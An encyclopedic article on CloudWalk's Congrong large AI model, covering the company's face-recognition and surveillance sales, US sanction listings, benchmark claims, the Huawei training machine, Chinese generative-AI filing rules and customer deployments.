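# Congrong, the large AI model of the Chinese face-recognition company CloudWalk

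## CloudWalk's face-recognition business and the US sanctions

Congrong (从容, sometimes translated as "Calm" or "Comfort") is a family of large AI models from the Chinese company CloudWalk Technology (云从科技). "Large model" is the usual Chinese term for a big neural network trained on broad data and then adapted to many tasks. CloudWalk launched Congrong on 18 May 2023 for government and business customers. By then the company had spent eight years selling face recognition, mostly to banks, airports and police forces, and three US government departments had put it on lists that restrict dealings with it. A Brazilian payments company also called CloudWalk is unrelated.

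### Founding, money and listing

Zhou Xi, a specialist in pattern recognition, founded CloudWalk in the spring of 2015 after leaving the Chinese Academy of Sciences, the country's main state research body. The company is based in Guangzhou.

The Guangzhou municipal government probably first invested in CloudWalk in 2017, and someone else probably funded the company's first two years. The city's money is commonly described as CloudWalk's initial funding, but the company had already been in business for two years. In 2017 it also raised about $379 million from investors including Shunwei Capital, Oriza Holdings and Puhua Capital in a round labelled Series B, which normally follows at least one earlier round.

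In its Notice of Availability of Designation of Chinese Military Companies (2026), the US Department of Defense described CloudWalk as indirectly owned by SASAC, the Chinese commission that holds the central government's stakes in companies. The department did not give the size of the holding. It is less clear when the state became involved.

In 2021, the Shanghai Stock Exchange accepted CloudWalk's application to list, while the company was still making heavy losses and China was tightening its rules on personal data. Trading began in May 2022, at a share price that put the company 29% below its pre-listing valuation.

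### What face recognition does, and who bought it

In modern face recognition, a neural network turns a photograph of a face into a list of a few hundred numbers. The network is trained to give similar lists for two photographs of the same person and dissimilar lists for different people. Software then scores how close two lists are and reports a match if the score passes a threshold the operator chose.

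The simpler use is one-to-one checking, in which a person claims an identity and the software compares the face at the camera with the single photograph on file for it. Banks want this so they can open accounts and approve transactions remotely, and CloudWalk became the main supplier of face recognition to the Bank of China and the brokerage Haitong Securities.

In one-to-many search, the software compares a face, perhaps from a street camera, with every face in a database and returns the closest ones. The person does not claim an identity and may not know that the search is happening. False matches also increase with the size of the database. If the chance of a false match in one comparison is *f*, and the database holds *N* people, a search produces about *N* × *f* wrong candidates on average. With *f* at one in a million, a bank that compares each customer with one claimed identity would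 accept about one random impostor in a million attempts, but a search of ten million faces would return about ten innocent people. The operator can reduce that number by raising the threshold for a match, but the search will then miss more of the people it is meant to find.

Police forces are the obvious customers for search, and CloudWalk was still selling to them after 2023. In April 2019 Paul Mozur of the *New York Times* quoted the company's website as saying that its technology could recognise "sensitive groups of people". (Best Practice AI, a site that collects AI case studies, has reprinted part of his article.) The website gave the example of a neighbourhood where one Uyghur lived. If six Uyghurs appeared there within 20 days, the system would immediately alert law enforcement. The Uyghurs are a mostly Muslim people whose homeland is Xinjiang, in China's far west. The software would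 not need to identify anyone by name to raise this alarm, but it would have to sort faces by apparent ethnicity and count how many different ones appeared.

In 2018 CloudWalk also agreed to supply the government of Zimbabwe with a surveillance network covering the country's main transport hubs and a national database of faces. According to the U.S. Department of the Treasury, in *Treasury Identifies Eight Chinese Tech Firms*, the agreement required Zimbabwe to send images from the network to CloudWalk's offices in China, so that the company could improve its software's recognition of people with different skin pigmentation. A face-recognition model distinguishes faces well only if they resemble the faces it was trained on, and a Chinese company would have had few African faces to train with. The agreement therefore made Zimbabwe a supplier of training data as well as a customer, and the people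 whose faces made up that data had no say in it. The Treasury described the terms of the agreement but not how much of the network CloudWalk actually built.

### The Entity List, 2020

The US Commerce Department acted first, by adding CloudWalk to the Entity List. Its Bureau of Industry and Security keeps this list of foreign parties to whom exporters may not send specified US goods, software and technology without a licence. According to the law firm Baker McKenzie, the department announced the listing on 22 May 2020, and it took effect on 5 June, when the rule appeared in the Federal Register, the US government's official gazette. Commerce listed 33 parties that day under two rules, 24 of them over military concerns and nine, including CloudWalk, over Xinjiang.

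The Bureau of Industry and Security wrote in *Addition of Certain Entities to the Entity List* (2020) that the nine entities were implicated in human rights abuses in China's campaign of "repression, mass arbitrary detention, forced labor and high-technology surveillance" against Uyghurs, Kazakhs and other Muslim minorities in Xinjiang. It found that a police forensic institute and a textile company were "engaging in" activities contrary to US foreign policy interests, while CloudWalk and six other technology firms were "enabling" such activities. The charge against CloudWalk is therefore that it supplied tools to the people who carried out the repression.

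The licence requirement for CloudWalk covers everything subject to US export rules, including American products wherever they are and some foreign products with American content or technology in them. It applies whether CloudWalk is the buyer, a middleman or the final user, and none of the usual licence exceptions is available. The bureau reviews applications with a presumption of denial, except for a few categories that it considers case by case. These are chiefly protective and detection equipment, including retail and medical goods that protect against chemical or biological agents. The entry also covers four other names that CloudWalk uses, including that of its Chongqing company.

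The listing does not stop American firms from buying CloudWalk's products or investors from owning its shares, and it does not affect CloudWalk's sales inside China of products whose components fall outside US rules. For a company that trains neural networks, its main effect is restricted access to American chips and software, which is part of the background to CloudWalk's later use of Huawei hardware.

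The listing required "reasonable cause to believe, based on specific and articulable facts", but the bureau published none of those facts for any of the nine entities. The best public evidence about CloudWalk is the passage from its own website. A company has little reason to invent an ethnic alarm in its sales material, so the passage is strong evidence that CloudWalk offered one to the police. It is weaker evidence about Xinjiang, because a neighbourhood with a single Uyghur resident sounds like somewhere in eastern or central China, and Mozur's investigation was largely about police use of the technology outside Xinjiang. Hong Kong Free Press (2019), reporting on that investigation, named Hangzhou and Wenzhou among the cities where police were using AI to pick out Uyghurs, and relayed the claim that one city in central China had run such checks 500,000 times in a month. Those reports describe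 police practice in general and can't be tied to a particular company's software. Mozur also reported that, according to people he had spoken to, the systems were imperfect in practice.

### The Treasury's investment ban, 2021

On 16 December 2021 the Treasury named CloudWalk and seven other technology firms as part of what it calls the Chinese military-industrial complex. All eight were already on the Entity List. The Treasury wrote that CloudWalk had developed software designed to track members of ethnic minorities, including Tibetans and Uyghurs, and to alert the authorities when too many people gathered in one place. It also cited the Zimbabwe agreement.

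This is more detailed than the Commerce notice, though its description of the alarm is so close to the website passage that the two may well have a common origin. The Treasury was more specific about some of the other firms. It wrote that SenseNets had at one point been tracking more than 2.5 million people in Xinjiang, that the drone maker DJI had supplied the region's public security bureau, and that a subsidiary of Dawning had built a computing centre in the regional capital, Urumqi, used to monitor people there. For CloudWalk it named no customer, contract or installation in Xinjiang. There is good public evidence that CloudWalk built tools for ethnic surveillance, but the public case that those tools ran in Xinjiang rests mostly on the US government's statements, which may draw on intelligence it has not released.

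The measure forbids "US persons", meaning American citizens, residents and companies, to buy or sell CloudWalk's publicly traded securities. It also covers derivatives of those securities and products designed to give exposure to them, so an index fund cannot hold them on an American's behalf. The ban is narrower than the one on all US investment in CloudWalk that some summaries describe. Baker McKenzie notes that the list does not impose full blocking sanctions, which freeze a target's assets and cut it off from almost all dealings with Americans. The Treasury still allows ordinary trade with CloudWalk.

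The timing was odd because CloudWalk had no publicly traded shares when the ban was announced or when it took effect. Under the Treasury's entry, reproduced in BankersOnline's *OFAC updates its lists* (2021), the ban began on 14 February 2022 and existing holders had until 16 December 2022 to sell. The ban's practical effect was to bar American investors from CloudWalk's Shanghai listing in May 2022, a share sale that was already having trouble with its price.

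### The Defense Department's list, 2022

The third list has the most alarming name but probably the least effect on CloudWalk. Section 1260H of the defence budget law for 2021 requires the Defense Department to publish a list of "Chinese military companies" that operate directly or indirectly in the United States. The department added CloudWalk on 5 October 2022, in a batch of 13 companies, as Export Compliance Daily reported in *DOD Adds to List of Companies With Ties to Chinese Military* (2022).

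A company need not make weapons to be listed. It qualifies if it has specified ties to China's armed forces or to certain other state bodies, or if it is a "military-civil fusion contributor", a civilian firm that helps the country's defence industry. In June 2026 the Department of Defense gave two reasons for listing CloudWalk: its indirect ownership by and affiliation with SASAC, and state assistance through its designation as a "Little Giant", a government label for promising specialised smaller firms. The department gave the same two reasons for listing Unitree, which makes robots. Neither reason concerns Xinjiang, and CloudWalk's entry contains no mention of sales to the Chinese military, so the listing is not evidence that CloudWalk builds military systems.

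At first the list's main effect was to embarrass the companies on it. A designation still does not by itself impose sanctions or prohibit commercial transactions, according to Morrison Foerster's *DoD Expands the Section 1260H "Chinese Military Companies" List* (2026), but Congress has since attached consequences to it. The law firm WilmerHale describes two in *Pentagon Adds 65 New Entities to the 1260H List* (2026). Since 30 June 2026 the Pentagon has been barred from signing, renewing or extending contracts with a listed company or anything it controls. From 30 June 2027 it may not sign contracts for goods or services that include a listed company's products, with an exception for components. A related rule bars it from contracting with firms whose lobbyists also work for listed companies. CloudWalk's customers are overwhelmingly Chinese, so it seems unlikely to lose much business directly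 because of these rules.

Law firms now warn companies on the Defense Department's list that the Treasury may ban trading in their shares next. CloudWalk was already under heavier measures, including such a ban, when the Pentagon listed it.

### Replies from the company and from Beijing

In January 2025 the Defense Department published a new edition of its list. TechNode (2025), citing the Chinese outlet Jiemian, reported that the department had added CloudWalk, Tencent, the battery maker CATL and SenseTime, another face-recognition company. This was wrong for CloudWalk, which had been on the list for more than two years. TechNode also reported that the affected companies had issued statements disputing that they were military companies. Tencent called its inclusion a mistake and CATL denied ever taking part in military activity, but such denials don't address the ethnic alarm on CloudWalk's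 website.

Beijing, which denies that it abuses Uyghurs, has objected to the lists as a whole more than to the treatment of any one firm. When the Pentagon added Alibaba, Baidu and BYD to its list in June 2026, the Foreign Ministry accused Washington of overstretching national security and promised "necessary measures". These came two weeks later. Xinhua reported in *China adds 10 U.S. entities to export control list* (2026) that from 22 June the Commerce Ministry had banned exports of dual-use items (goods with both civilian and military uses) to ten American firms, including the drone maker Teal Drones and two rare-earth companies, MP Materials and USA Rare Earth. A ministry spokesperson explicitly tied the ban to the Pentagon's additions, which did not include CloudWalk because it was already listed.

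### Where the listings stand in late 2026

CloudWalk is on the Defense Department's June 2026 list, which the law requires the department to revise at least once a year. The department removed ten companies from that edition because it concluded that they did not operate in the United States.

The evidence for the other two lists is second-hand. In June 2026, FEOC Platform, a compliance database, still showed CloudWalk on the Entity List, and SpyLedger, a set of dossiers on surveillance companies, showed both the Commerce and the Treasury listings. Neither is an official register, and six months have passed, so it is very likely but not certain that CloudWalk is still on both lists in December 2026. Getting off the Entity List is hard. A company can apply in writing under the current rules of the Bureau of Industry and Security, but removal requires a unanimous vote by a committee with members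 from Commerce, State, Defense, Energy and sometimes the Treasury, while adding a name requires only a majority, according to the procedure the bureau described in 2020.

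## The 2023 launch and the model's test scores

Investors were betting on CloudWalk's large model months before the company unveiled it. Yicai Global reported ten days before the launch that the shares had almost quadrupled in early 2023 amid excitement over OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT. They then fell by more than 40% in about five weeks, after CloudWalk announced that its 2022 revenue had dropped 51% to 526 million yuan and that it had lost 869 million yuan.

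CloudWalk was also trying to raise about 3.6 billion yuan, nearly seven times its annual revenue, by selling new shares to selected investors. All the money was for large-model research. The broker sponsoring the sale, CSC Financial (中信建投证券), estimated the cost of servers and other equipment at 2.09 billion yuan in its reply to questions from the Shanghai Stock Exchange, *关于云从科技集团股份有限公司向特定对象发行股票申请文件的审核问询函回复* (2023). So the company had a strong reason to show a working model soon.

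### The launch demonstration

Zhou Xi, CloudWalk's founder and chairman, presented Congrong on 18 May 2023. The demonstration covered conversation, programming, writing and problem-solving, according to Xinzhiyuan's *The "calm" big model of Yuncong Technology has been officially released* (2023), a Chinese news report available in machine translation. CloudWalk also compared Congrong with OpenAI's models on real exam questions. Congrong answered faster than ChatGPT but got 71% right, compared with 73.34% for ChatGPT and 86.34% for GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. Zhou conceded that GPT-4 was well ahead of every other large model and that CloudWalk had a long way to go.

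Cao Pei (曹佩), a Pacific Securities analyst who rated CloudWalk's shares a "buy", wrote in *华为 AI 一体机合作伙伴，定增投入大模型研发* (2023) that the questions came from the *zhongkao*, the exam that Chinese pupils take at about 15 to enter senior high school. Cao described the result as "close to ChatGPT".

Whether 71% is really lower than 73.34% depends on the number of questions, which neither Cao nor Xinzhiyuan gives. Suppose we treat the two models as independent samples, with true success rates *p* and *q*. For the gap to be statistically significant at the 5% level, the number of questions has to be at least

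1.96² × [*p*(1 − *p*) + *q*(1 − *q*)] / (*p* − *q*)²

With *p* = 0.71 and *q* = 0.7334, the formula gives about 2,800 questions. Fewer are needed if both models answer the same questions, as they did here, because a question that is hard for one is usually hard for the other. If exactly one of them was right on a fifth of the questions, about 1,400 would be enough. A launch event is unlikely to have used even that many, so the demonstration probably could not show whether Congrong or ChatGPT was better. By the same formula, GPT-4's 15-point lead would be significant with only 53 questions.

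The scores are believable as a rough guide, since CloudWalk is unlikely to have rigged a comparison that its own model lost. But CloudWalk chose the questions and ran the test, and the exam was in Chinese, which probably suited its model better than OpenAI's. Old exam papers are also easy to find online, so any of the three models may have seen some of the questions in training. The speed advantage is weaker evidence than the scores, because response time depends heavily on the hardware and on how many people are using the service.

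### What Congrong consists of

Congrong is a set of models sold under one name. A company case study on the news site 环球网 (Huanqiu) lists models for language, vision, speech, writing code and generating images. The product diagram in *2023 年年度报告摘要*, the summary of CloudWalk's 2023 annual report, shows language, vision and speech models, plus "multimodal" models that handle several kinds of input together. CloudWalk adapts these models for particular industries or companies, and sells applications that use them, such as customer-service agents and document-reading software.

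The underlying platform is CWOS, which CloudWalk calls a "human-machine collaborative operating system". It runs on top of an ordinary operating system, manages computing power, algorithms and data, and gives developers a standard way to use them. CloudWalk was already selling face recognition on CWOS, so a bank or city government that had the platform could in principle add a language model without replacing its cameras and databases.

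Cao wrote that CloudWalk also announced industry models for government, finance, manufacturing, education and games at the launch. CSC Financial, however, told the stock exchange that as of 30 June, six weeks after the launch, work on the industry models was still at the "pre-research" stage, and CloudWalk and its partners were running tests on smaller models. It said CloudWalk had confirmed that its method worked for dialogue but had not yet tried it on code. CloudWalk had not started to build large models into CWOS, but planned to do so between late 2023 and mid-2024.

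In its second letter of questions, *关于云从科技集团股份有限公司向特定对象发行股票申请文件的第二轮审核问询函* (2023), the exchange noted that three of the project's four parts had not begun, and asked whether CloudWalk had enough computing power and could finish on time. The timetable covers only the work that the share sale was meant to fund, and CloudWalk may have done more outside it. Still, the timetable casts doubt on whether finished industry models were on sale in May.

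CloudWalk's descriptions of Congrong omit much of what an engineer would want to know. The annual report summary discusses uses for the model at length but does not give its architecture or number of parameters (the adjustable values that a network learns in training), or describe the training data. The most specific figure on data comes from CSC Financial, which reported that by June 2023 CloudWalk had labelled more than 600,000 high-quality examples and was adding about 100,000 a month. Developers use such examples in the later stages of training, when they show a model good answers in a given field and then reward it for answers that people prefer. There are far too few of them to teach a model language, and CloudWalk has not said what text it used for that.

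It is also unclear whether CloudWalk trained its language model from scratch or started from another laboratory's open model. The company says it developed Congrong itself, but a developer can say that in either case. In its account of the project, CSC Financial describes a general "foundation" model as the starting point for the industry models but does not name it. CloudWalk's own pre-trained models had fewer than ten billion parameters before 2023, so Congrong was a big increase in size, which starting from an open model would have made easier. Cost doesn't settle the question, since CSC Financial cited an estimate of about $1.4 million for one training run of GPT-3, an earlier OpenAI model, and CloudWalk had raised about $250 million on the stock market the year before.

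### C-Eval and version 1.5

According to Cao, CloudWalk released version 1.5 on 21 August 2023 in sizes ranging from billions to hundreds of billions of parameters. The main industry model had 13 billion. CloudWalk made it by distillation, which means training a small model to imitate the answers of a larger one. The larger model had at least 100 billion parameters. The small model costs less to run and keeps much of the larger one's ability on the tasks it was trained on. CloudWalk said version 1.5 ranked fourth overall on C-Eval and first among models with tens of billions of parameters.

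C-Eval is a Chinese-language exam for AI models. It has 13,948 multiple-choice questions in 52 subjects, at four levels from middle school to professional qualifications, according to LLM Stats' *C-Eval*. Each question has four options, so guessing scores about 25%. The tester can give the model each question alone or with a few solved examples. Software then checks the model's answers against a key and averages the accuracy over the subjects. With about 14,000 questions, C-Eval is big enough that a gap of two or three points is very unlikely to be luck, so it avoids the main weakness of the launch demonstration.

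C-Eval's weakness is that developers could enter their own models. The C-Eval team ran some models itself, but it also invited anyone, on its *Leaderboard* page, to submit results at any time. The organisers kept the answers to the main test questions private, so a developer had to upload its model's choices for marking. A high mark shows that a developer submitted thousands of correct answers, but the organisers could not tell from these whether the named model had produced them, how many versions the developer had tried first, or whether it had trained the model on very similar questions. Training on similar questions is the biggest worry, because Chinese exam questions are plentiful online and practising on them raises a model's exam score much more than its usefulness to a bank.

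Cao also reported that the 13-billion-parameter model beat ChatGPT in 44 of 52 test categories and GPT-4 in 29. These are almost certainly C-Eval results, since C-Eval has exactly 52 subjects. Two equally good models would each win about 26 subjects, give or take four, so Congrong clearly beat ChatGPT, but its result against GPT-4 is consistent with a tie. In May, Congrong had scored 15 points below GPT-4 on questions for 15-year-olds. Three months later, a small version apparently matched GPT-4 on exams that went up to professional level. The two tests are different, but much of such a rapid gain probably came from training on exam questions.

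Huanqiu went further and placed Congrong's "comprehensive strength" among the top five in the world. The model's C-Eval ranking doesn't support that claim. C-Eval tests exam knowledge in Chinese, so foreign laboratories had little reason to enter, and neither Huanqiu nor Cao gives the score behind the ranking. The result did little for CloudWalk's share price. In mid-October the shares stood at 13.32 yuan, about half their 8 May price, adjusted for a bonus issue in June.

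C-Eval has since become too easy to separate the best models. Alibaba's Qwen3.6 Plus leads LLM Stats' table with 93.3%, and the top three are within a point of each other, so Congrong's fourth place in August 2023 is almost no guide to where it would rank in 2026. University researchers have also run their own rankings, which avoid the problem of self-submission. In *Evaluation of Multimodal Reasoning for Large Language Models in the Chinese Contexts*, Jiang, Lu and colleagues tested how well models reason about text and images together. OpenAI's GPT-5 came first with 91%, and a model from SenseTime, CloudWalk's old rival in face recognition, shared 11th place with 80%. Congrong is not in the top 17, though the researchers may not have tested it.

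### The pedestrian model

CloudWalk specialised in computer vision, and in August 2023 it announced a large model for analysing pedestrians. According to Liangjiang New Area's *China's AI-focused company sets new world records* (2023), a notice from the Chongqing development zone where CloudWalk has a subsidiary, the model recognises a person's sex and approximate age, their clothes and accessories, what they are carrying (a phone, a handbag, a knife) and what they are doing with it, such as smoking or taking a photograph.

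CloudWalk claimed world records on four public datasets. Three of them, PA-100K, RAP V2 and PETA, contain pictures of pedestrians, largely from surveillance cameras, with a list of attributes for each person. The software has to decide whether each attribute is present. The usual score averages two rates: the share of people with the attribute whom the software flags, and the share of people without it whom the software does not flag. Plain accuracy would be misleading for rare attributes. If one person in a thousand carries a knife, software that never reports a knife is right 99.9% of the time but scores only 50% on this average. The fourth dataset, HICO-DET, contains ordinary photographs in which the software has to find a person and an object and name what the person is doing with the object.

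The annual report summary repeats the claim and adds that CloudWalk beat Alibaba and Hitachi, among others. But neither it nor the Liangjiang notice gives a score, so there is no way to tell how large the margins were. The datasets also come with their answers, so developers score their own models. CloudWalk has better evidence for its face recognition, for which it claimed two records in 2023 in the FRVT, a test in which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology runs each company's software on images the company has never seen.

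The most commercially important claim, according to Liangjiang New Area, is that the model needs only 1% as much data as CloudWalk's earlier purpose-built models to reach a similar result. The idea is sound. An older system learned each task from scratch, so a detector for missing hard hats might have needed 10,000 labelled pictures. A model already trained on a huge number of images of people can recognise heads, hats and postures, so 100 pictures may be enough to adapt it to the new task. But the 1% excludes the data used in that first stage of training, and neither the notice nor Huanqiu says which tasks CloudWalk measured or how close "similar" was, so the figure is best treated as a favourable example rather than an average.

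The notice mentions safety monitoring in mines and on construction sites, where pictures of real accidents are scarce. CloudWalk's annual report presents the same technology as a way to meet security customers' repeated requests for new kinds of pedestrian analysis, most of which required custom development. The report says the last 1% of performance could cost as much as everything before it. A large model that needs only light adjustment for each new request would make these orders much cheaper to fill. The report proposes the model for streets, residential neighbourhoods, schools and hospitals, and its product list also includes a video-analysis system for the police and face-search software for databases of a billion people.

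The pedestrian model continued CloudWalk's surveillance work and lowered its cost. The notice does not list ethnicity among the attributes, but the method works for any visible trait for which someone can supply labelled pictures. CloudWalk, which had once advertised an alarm for Uyghurs, would now need far fewer labelled pictures to build one.

CloudWalk reported other vision results for 2023 that support the same conclusion. It claimed four records for software that uses a description in words to track an object through a video, and its multimodal model won a contest in detecting fine-grained human activity at ICCV, a leading computer-vision conference. The contest result is stronger evidence because CloudWalk competed directly against other teams, including Waseda University and SoftBank.

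### The machine built with Huawei

On 6 July 2023, at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai, CloudWalk and Huawei presented a machine for training and running Congrong. It combines Huawei's Ascend AI chips with CloudWalk's models and software. The machine is meant for customers who want to adapt a model on their own premises. A bank, for example, could train the model on internal documents without sending them to an outside data centre.

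Cao gives the machine's speed as 2.5 petaflops (2.5 million billion calculations a second, on 16-bit numbers) and its training rate as 8,000 tokens, or word fragments, a second. Training takes roughly six calculations per parameter for each token, so a model with 13 billion parameters would use about a quarter of the machine's peak speed at that rate, which is believable. A model with 100 billion would need nearly twice the peak, so the 8,000-token rate must refer to one of the smaller versions. At that rate, the machine could train on 100 million tokens of a customer's documents in about three and a half hours. It would take four years to train on a trillion tokens, a typical amount for training a language model from scratch in 2023, so it is a machine for adapting existing models.

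Sources disagree about the date. Gao wrote on 31 October, in *Chinese AI startup CloudWalk Technology jointly launches a large language model integrated machine with Huawei*, that the two companies were still about to release the product. The July date is more likely correct, since CloudWalk's annual report also says that the product first appeared at the conference. Gao may have been describing the start of sales or a later model.

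US export controls probably played a part in the choice of Huawei's chips. CSC Financial warned investors that the Entity List restricted the supply of some core hardware for the large-model project. CloudWalk had plans to substitute Chinese products, it said, but the restrictions might still affect the cost and performance of what the company bought. The same document names Huawei as a possible supplier of servers and its Ascend business as a computing partner. However, the warning concerns the whole project, and CSC Financial does not give the restrictions as the reason for the Ascend machine. Cao explains the partnership by what each side brought to it, CloudWalk's industry data and Huawei's chips, and Gao doesn't mention export controls.

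CloudWalk had not moved entirely to Huawei. Gao reported that it had also adapted its models to chips from Cambricon, another Chinese company, and had agreements with the server maker Sugon and the cloud provider UCloud. CloudWalk's annual report for 2023 still listed Nvidia, AMD and Qualcomm among the makers of chips its software could run on.

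## Registration and customers, 2023 to 2025

CloudWalk launched Congrong less than two months before China issued its first rules for generative AI. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, and six other government bodies issued the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services on 10 July 2023. The measures took effect on 15 August, six days before CloudWalk released version 1.5. They cover services that generate text, images, audio or video for the public in mainland China, and they build on an older system for registering algorithms. A company that sells language models may have to complete three procedures.

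### The three procedures

Algorithm filing is the oldest. It applies to online services that can influence public opinion or mobilise people, and the provider must complete it within ten working days of starting the service. CloudWalk's home city, Guangzhou, explains the steps in an official guide, *广州市算法备案、大模型备案及登记指引*. A company first registers on the regulator's website. Once the regulator approves the registration, the company describes its algorithm and the product that uses it or, if it only supplies technology to others, how it supplies that technology. It also submits a signed undertaking, an account of how it meets its responsibility for the algorithm's safety, a self-assessment and a short description for publication. Since the company writes these documents itself, an algorithm filing mostly shows that the regulator has a description of the algorithm.

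A month after Congrong's launch, the regulator published a list of 41 companies working on AI-generated content, according to TechNode's *China's cyberspace administration launches register for AI services* (2023). TechNode named six of the bigger ones, including Baidu and Alibaba, but not CloudWalk.

Generative AI service filing is much more demanding. Under Article 17 of the measures, a generative service that can influence opinion or mobilise people needs a security assessment as well as an algorithm filing. According to the Guangzhou guide, the company gets a form from the regulator's provincial office, carries out its own assessment and submits a file covering the model's training data, data-labelling rules, privacy policy, blocked keywords and test questions. It also provides test accounts with and without its extra content filters, so officials can see the model's unfiltered answers.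 The provincial office checks the documents and tests the model. If the model passes, the national regulator reviews it again. The regulator issues a number if the model passes this second review; otherwise, the company has to start over.

Local registration is for products that call a model that has already been through this process, such as a travel company's chatbot that runs on Baidu's model. The paperwork is similar, but the company does not have to submit a security assessment report. This route has grown quickly. Digital Policy Alert's *Published CAC Domestic Generative AI Services Filing List* lists 302 filed services and 105 registered products at the end of 2024. Six months later there were 439 and 233, according to MLex's *China registers 439 generative AI services under interim rules, says Internet regulator* (2025).

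The review for a generative AI filing mainly covers content and data. The measures forbid output that incites subversion, promotes ethnic hatred or damages the country's image, among other things, and they require lawful sources for training data and for any underlying model. The guide's list of documents does not include accuracy scores or proof that the company trained the model itself, so a filing would not confirm Congrong's test results or show whether CloudWalk started from another laboratory's open model.

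The measures also don't cover most of CloudWalk's older business, because face recognition does not generate content. They require providers to prevent ethnic discrimination when designing algorithms and choosing training data. But they probably wouldn't cover an alarm sold to the police for detecting Uyghurs, since it neither generates content nor serves the public. Other Chinese laws might apply to it.

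### The exemption for services not offered to the public

Article 2 exempts companies, research institutes and other organisations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China. Duan Zhichao and colleagues at the law firm Han Kun wrote in *平衡与发展* (2023) that this lightens the burden on developers during research and reassures companies that want to use generative AI internally.

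This exemption matters a lot for Congrong because CloudWalk sells it mainly to institutions. A machine that helps prosecutors review case files seems clearly exempt because only prosecutors use it, and so does a bank's internal tool for reading documents. But the public can still use a model sold to an institution, for example if an airport installs a Congrong chatbot for passengers or a property manager offers one to residents. The measures do not define "the public", but they define a "user" as an organisation or an individual, and they count supplying a model through a programming interface as providing a service. A seller therefore can't assume that it is exempt just because its customers are organisations.

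Even a public service needs a filing only if it can influence opinion or mobilise people. The stricter April 2023 draft would have required a security assessment before any public launch, according to the Library of Congress's *China: Generative AI Measures Finalized*. A chatbot that lets passengers ask a language model anything might influence opinion, but one that only gives flight times and directions to the gate is unlikely to.

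CloudWalk would have a commercial reason to file Congrong even if the law did not require it. Customers can use the easier local registration only if the underlying model is filed, so an unfiled Congrong would be less attractive to any customer planning a public service. Other companies that sell to businesses filed their models. One batch of 14 approvals included several models for particular industries, according to the South China Morning Post's *China approves 14 large language models and enterprise applications*.

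Consumer apps faced the most pressure to register. Xie Shipo and Zhao Pan of Han Kun reported in *生成式人工智能服务算法备案和安全评估要求初步分析* (2023) that a leading app store removed almost 100 apps offering ChatGPT-related services on 31 July 2023, saying the apps lacked the necessary licences. CloudWalk was less exposed because it mostly installs its software for institutions and does not depend on app stores.

### Whether Congrong has a filing

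There is no confirmed filing name, entity, province, date or number for Congrong under any of the three procedures. The regulator publishes a regularly updated list of generative AI filings, so an entry there would confirm a filing under that procedure. The entry could be under the name of a CloudWalk subsidiary or a different product name.

CloudWalk's 2023 annual report summary mentions the Interim Measures among the policies affecting its industry but does not report a filing. The account of the company's technology and awards in its 2025 annual report summary (云从科技, 2026) does not mention one either. This is weak evidence that Congrong has no filing. CloudWalk includes minor industry awards in these documents and might be expected to advertise an official approval, but it has no obligation to do so. It remains unclear whether Congrong is registered.

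### Signed partnerships

In August 2023 CSC Financial named seven organisations that had signed agreements to develop industry models with CloudWalk. They were Digital China Information Service (神州信息) in finance, PCI Technology (佳都科技) in transport, the liquor maker Jinshiyuan (今世缘) in manufacturing, Youzu (游族网络) in games, the Shenzhen Press Group in media and entertainment, Aideng Technology (艾登科技) in healthcare, and the measurement company 中检计量溯源 in quality control. CSC Financial did not give the value of any agreement.

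An agreement to develop a model together is not yet a sale, and CSC Financial wrote in the same document that no company in the field had a mature commercial product of this kind.

According to an undated case study by Huanqiu, CloudWalk and Youzu were researching a language model for games, to help develop and publish titles including a series based on the science-fiction novel *The Three-Body Problem*. Youzu would also use the model in upgrades to more than ten games already on the market. The case study does not name any game released with Congrong's help or any task that Youzu's staff had handed over to it.

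The work for Jinshiyuan may have had little to do with a language model. Huanqiu describes a system that gives every person, post, machine and process in the business an identifier and links data from different sources, so that managers can follow operations from suppliers to customers. Such systems are useful in a factory, but companies were building them long before ChatGPT. Huanqiu calls this one a "large model" without explaining what the model contributes.

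CloudWalk, PCI and a state-owned transport group in Chongqing released a city traffic model called Zhixing (知行). CloudWalk's partners made it by training Congrong further on traffic knowledge. Huanqiu presents it as a tool for monitoring roads and predicting congestion, but does not name a city that was using it or report any effect on traffic. PCI was CloudWalk's third-largest shareholder at the end of 2023, with 3.64% of the shares, so it was not an independent customer and stood to gain if investors liked the announcement. It had cut its stake to 1.17% by the end of 2025.

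The most likely case of a customer using Congrong in its operations is the port of Tianjin. In its 2023 summary, CloudWalk reported that it had begun developing a port model, PortGPT, with Huawei and the port's operator. In its 2025 summary, it reported that the port had deployed the model and was scheduling cargo much more efficiently. This is better evidence than a signed agreement, because CloudWalk names the user and the task. But CloudWalk gives no figure for the improvement and does not say that PortGPT runs on Congrong. PortGPT may run partly or entirely on Pangu, Huawei's own family of large models.

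CloudWalk also reported in 2023 that finance and pharmaceutical companies had begun to use its document and medical models, without naming any of them.

### Products on offer

CloudWalk's annual report summaries describe several products that use Congrong to answer questions. Schools can buy a digital assistant that tells staff and students about teaching arrangements and campus rules. Housing estates can buy a "community service genie" (社区服务精灵), which answers residents' questions about safety and local shops and is meant to reduce the work of property managers. A similar guide for tourist sites explains the sights and helps visitors plan their visit.

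CloudWalk offers airports and stations a passenger service system. A digital human on a self-service terminal answers questions, and an augmented-reality display shows people the way. CloudWalk says the answers come from a "travel service large model". This is probably a version of Congrong, but the summary does not name Congrong or any airport that uses the system.

In 2024 CloudWalk launched Xunzhi (寻知), a machine that helps prosecutors review cases. According to the company's 2024 annual report summary (云从科技, 2025), the machine runs on Congrong and is the first AI agent in western China built for prosecutors' casework. CloudWalk does not name a prosecutor's office that bought it or give an error rate. The missing error rate is a serious omission for software that reads criminal files, because a busy prosecutor who relies on the machine's review may miss what it overlooks, such as a witness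 statement that contradicts the others.

Procurement notices would be the best evidence of which products CloudWalk sells and which it only advertises. CloudWalk says it generally wins work from governments, police forces, banks and airports through tenders or competitive negotiation, which often leave a public record of the buyer and the price. There is no confirmed notice with a price for Congrong. Even if there were, the price might be hard to interpret, because CloudWalk charges for its operating software by the number of copies or connected video channels, and for a complete system by the software, devices and services in it. A school's purchase of cameras, door locks and a Congrong assistant might be recorded with a single price for everything.

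### Banks and identity checks

CloudWalk says that more than 100 banks, including China's six big state-owned ones, have used its identity checks, which are separate from Congrong and work with fingerprints, finger veins, voices and irises as well as faces. CSC Financial wrote in August 2023 that CloudWalk had signed contracts for the head-office systems of more than 100 banks, which together had over 147,000 branches.

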